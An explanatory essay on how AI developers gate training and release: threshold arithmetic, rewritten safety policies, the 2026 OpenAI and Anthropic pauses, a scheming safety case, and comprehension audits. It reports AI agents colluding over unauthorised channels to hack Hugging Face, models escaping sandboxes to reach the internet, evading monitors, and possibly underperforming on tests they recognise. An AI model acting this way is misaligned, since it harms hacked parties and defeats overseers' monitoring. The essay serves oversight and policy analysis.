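To set up a gate, a developer decides what to measure, when to measure it, what result will stop the work and what evidence will restart it. Suppose the developer considers a model too dangerous for its current safeguards once the model succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. Testers measure the model every three months. If the model reaches that threshold, training stops until the developer has shown that stronger safeguards work.

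The threshold has to be lower than 40 hours, because the model may pass the danger level between two measurements. If its task length doubles every d months, and up to m months can pass before the next result arrives, the highest safe threshold is

threshold = danger level / 2^(m/d)

With a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is METR's estimate for software tasks, and a measurement every 3 months, the threshold is about 24 hours. If testers also need six weeks to produce each result while training continues, the threshold falls to about 19 hours, so the developer has to stop earlier.

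This assumes that the trend is steady and the test works. If the test is saturated, or the model recognises it and deliberately underperforms, the gate may close too late or never. The developer should also set the threshold before training, because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to find its results acceptable.

Assessment can be required before a model is trained further, before the developer's own staff use it, or before it is released. A requirement that applied only before release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the OpenAI agents behind it were running in an internal test. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI that models inside the laboratories often run without key safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that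 led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

Anthropic has since used all three kinds of gate. It postponed the training of its next model and the full internal use of another, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). It also held back some newer models from general release until it had better classifiers to detect misuse, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes.

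### Promises that developers can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The decision to pause now depends partly on how close competitors are, which has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

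OpenAI was also rewriting its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026 after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such a change can be justified, since the people who wrote the old rules had never seen a model like this one. But a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the developer can move it when a model gets close.

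In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a gate that all developers would share. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes the measurement, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Lower is better. The table gives OpenAI's figures for a fixed sample of its own code. The third column converts them into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms:

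| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, kind unknown |

Small changes in the score came with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear where. So developers could use the score to decide when to stop, but not what to look for after stopping.

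Under his proposal, developers would not cross a shared limit until their ability to understand and monitor models reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He has not set the limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

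Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers test on different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and reasoning at length makes a model more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

Pachocki, the chief scientist of a company building these models, also expects current auditing methods to work less well as models get better at detecting tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He thinks AI will help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to keep up with a surge in training methods that could come as early as 2027. His concern is close to Wiener's warning.

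### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work at least five times in the second half of 2026:

| What stopped | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed with tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Started |
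| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to at least January 2027 | Still on hold in early December |

The first two followed the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to METR's investigation, which Exame cites. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

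Here assessment lagged by about two months, although the first evidence was available from the start. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

OpenAI extended its monitoring during the August pause. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered every task in which a model used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token the model produces and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

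Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held back the largest run while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). The run started ten days after OpenAI announced this. OpenAI's stated condition included no measurement or threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had met it.

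On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also tested its defences in August, so either those tests missed the error or it arose afterwards. This time the company paused for 11 days and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and reported the problems to the makers of the software. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the search also helped people outside the company.

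The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit during an earlier pilot review that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

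During the September pause, OpenAI learned a good deal about the containment around its models in less than two weeks, but much less about the models themselves. Closing every escape route would not show why agents look for one or what else they have learned to do.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of assessment stopping a release. OpenAI dropped the launch after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes it harder to tell whether a fault is gone or is only better hidden.

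### Six weeks without a training run

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's delay on 30 November and said it had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Smaller research runs continue and make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

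Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company launched new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic had told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement in the filing could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

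Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research may go ahead. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before Anthropic uses it to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times his own company's wait. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

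### Arguing that a model is safe

Waiting is useful only if people know what evidence would justify going ahead. A safety case sets out that evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI proposed in September that developers make such a case before a large training run, and Pachocki later called for common standards for attacking safety cases before anyone first uses a model.

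Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument is short:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.
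3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months.

A single software change can pass through ordinary controls and cause severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

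These were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. The Knight Capital loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for a severe financial loss. But the accidents do weaken DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs.

DeepMind based that assumption on experience with human employees. Barrett and colleagues reply that AI systems act faster and on a larger scale, that copies of a model tend to fail in the same way, and that their output may be more than people can realistically review. Reviewers also get tired, trust automation too much and work under time pressure. DeepMind had not described its human oversight in practical terms.

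The second step has a different problem. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack these abilities in use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The case also needed an expiry condition, because it relies on the absence of abilities, many of which developers are working to improve.

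Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for deployment decisions, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or meant it only as research. They also praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize; with only a test score, they would have had no first step to challenge.

### Do the researchers understand what they approved?

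A safety case won't help much if the people who sign it don't understand the work behind it. AI now writes most of the new code at several leading developers. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

In October, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a gate that tests the researchers instead of the model. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers must explain the work without AI help, as a student defends a thesis.

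Auditors expect deep understanding of the design, the software's behavior and the reasons for each decision, and good familiarity with the results. At least one person must be able to answer questions on every important point. If nobody can, the work fails the audit, and the company must pause every release or internal use that depends on it until someone can. Repeated failures can lead to the suspension of all of a unit's releases.

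The auditors need to check only a sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

Nobody has yet tried holding training and release to the pace of assessment. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or about 52 hours per audit in total. The pilot would not require the company to stop anything.

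Their evidence that understanding is declining comes from public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared code reviews from early 2024 with reviews from the spring of 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. But regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so by rough arithmetic, the total number of comments per contributor may have stayed level or risen slightly. Reviewers seem to be doing about as much as before, but with much more code to review. Comments are only a rough sign of understanding, and these projects may differ from the work inside a frontier developer.

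The audits also don't require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team could pass every audit by explaining exactly how it trained a model and still not know what the model had learned.

### Does a pause hand the lead to somebody else?

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to manage the pace together, and the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators.

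In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete stop, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology could bring great benefits.

Some employees are more alarmed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". They also cite Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These are personal judgments, but both men had direct knowledge of the work.

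Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was not going to put on the brakes. Companies can delay unsafe models case by case, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This works if each company notices the danger and is willing to accept the delay.

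The main argument against pausing alone is that a developer that stops while the rest continue may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. According to Amodei, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead, or somewhat less if research continues in the meantime.

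So the argument is much stronger against a pause of a year than against one of two weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. The argument also assumes that the rivals who gain are no more careful than the company that paused. If they are more careful, losing the lead may make the world safer.

Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to improve its competitors' safety practices by staying at the frontier, but its presence there also speeds them up. He considers this a poor trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

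### Who can order a stop?

A developer's managers can stop a training run at once, but they also profit from continuing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that most outsiders can only ask, warn or publish. They want every developer to name the person who can stop a run and to show that somebody has used or tested that power.

Embedded evaluators also have no power to halt a developer's work, though their access can shorten the time before outsiders learn of a problem. METR has been examining Anthropic's models and safety practices since October. According to UNN, METR reported in November that AI assistance was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast.

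Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce serious risks. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are best suited to stopping a release. They apply to models offered on the European market, so they don't clearly cover a model that a company in California trains and uses only internally.

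Amodei's proposals for US law, which have not yet been enacted, would go further. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally. If a model posed unacceptable risks or its safeguards fell below the required standard, an authority could stop its training, internal use or release.

Any such authority would have to decide quickly, or it would build up a backlog like any other assessor. An automatic waiting period avoids part of this problem, because the developer has to wait even if the authority has not reached a decision.

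### When waiting produces knowledge

OpenAI's September pause was productive because OpenAI already had a specific question that people could answer in days, which was whether agents could get out of the test environment. It also had a way to find out and could repair whatever it found.

The timing of a pause also affects what people can learn during it. Anthropic's delay comes before pretraining. The company can use it to improve its security, training data and tests, but nobody can find out what the next model will have learned, because there is no new model to study. The 14-day wait comes after training, when assessors can study the finished model.

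Whether 14 days is long enough depends on the work. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about 78 person-days. Its six reviewers, working full-time and dividing the work perfectly, would have needed 13 working days, or about two and a half weeks. That is slightly longer than Anthropic's waiting period but well within 60 days. This estimate covers only one round of criticism and includes no time for DeepMind to reply or repair its argument.

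For some questions, neither 14 nor 90 days would be enough. The tools in AuditBench hardly helped on the hardest models, and using them for longer would probably not change that. Nobody can promise a better method by a given date. If Pachocki's limit took effect and no successor to today's monitors appeared, developers would have to choose between waiting indefinitely and moving the limit.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If Anthropic reported needing 40 days to check a model, for example, anyone could see that a 14-day wait would leave 26 days of checking to do.
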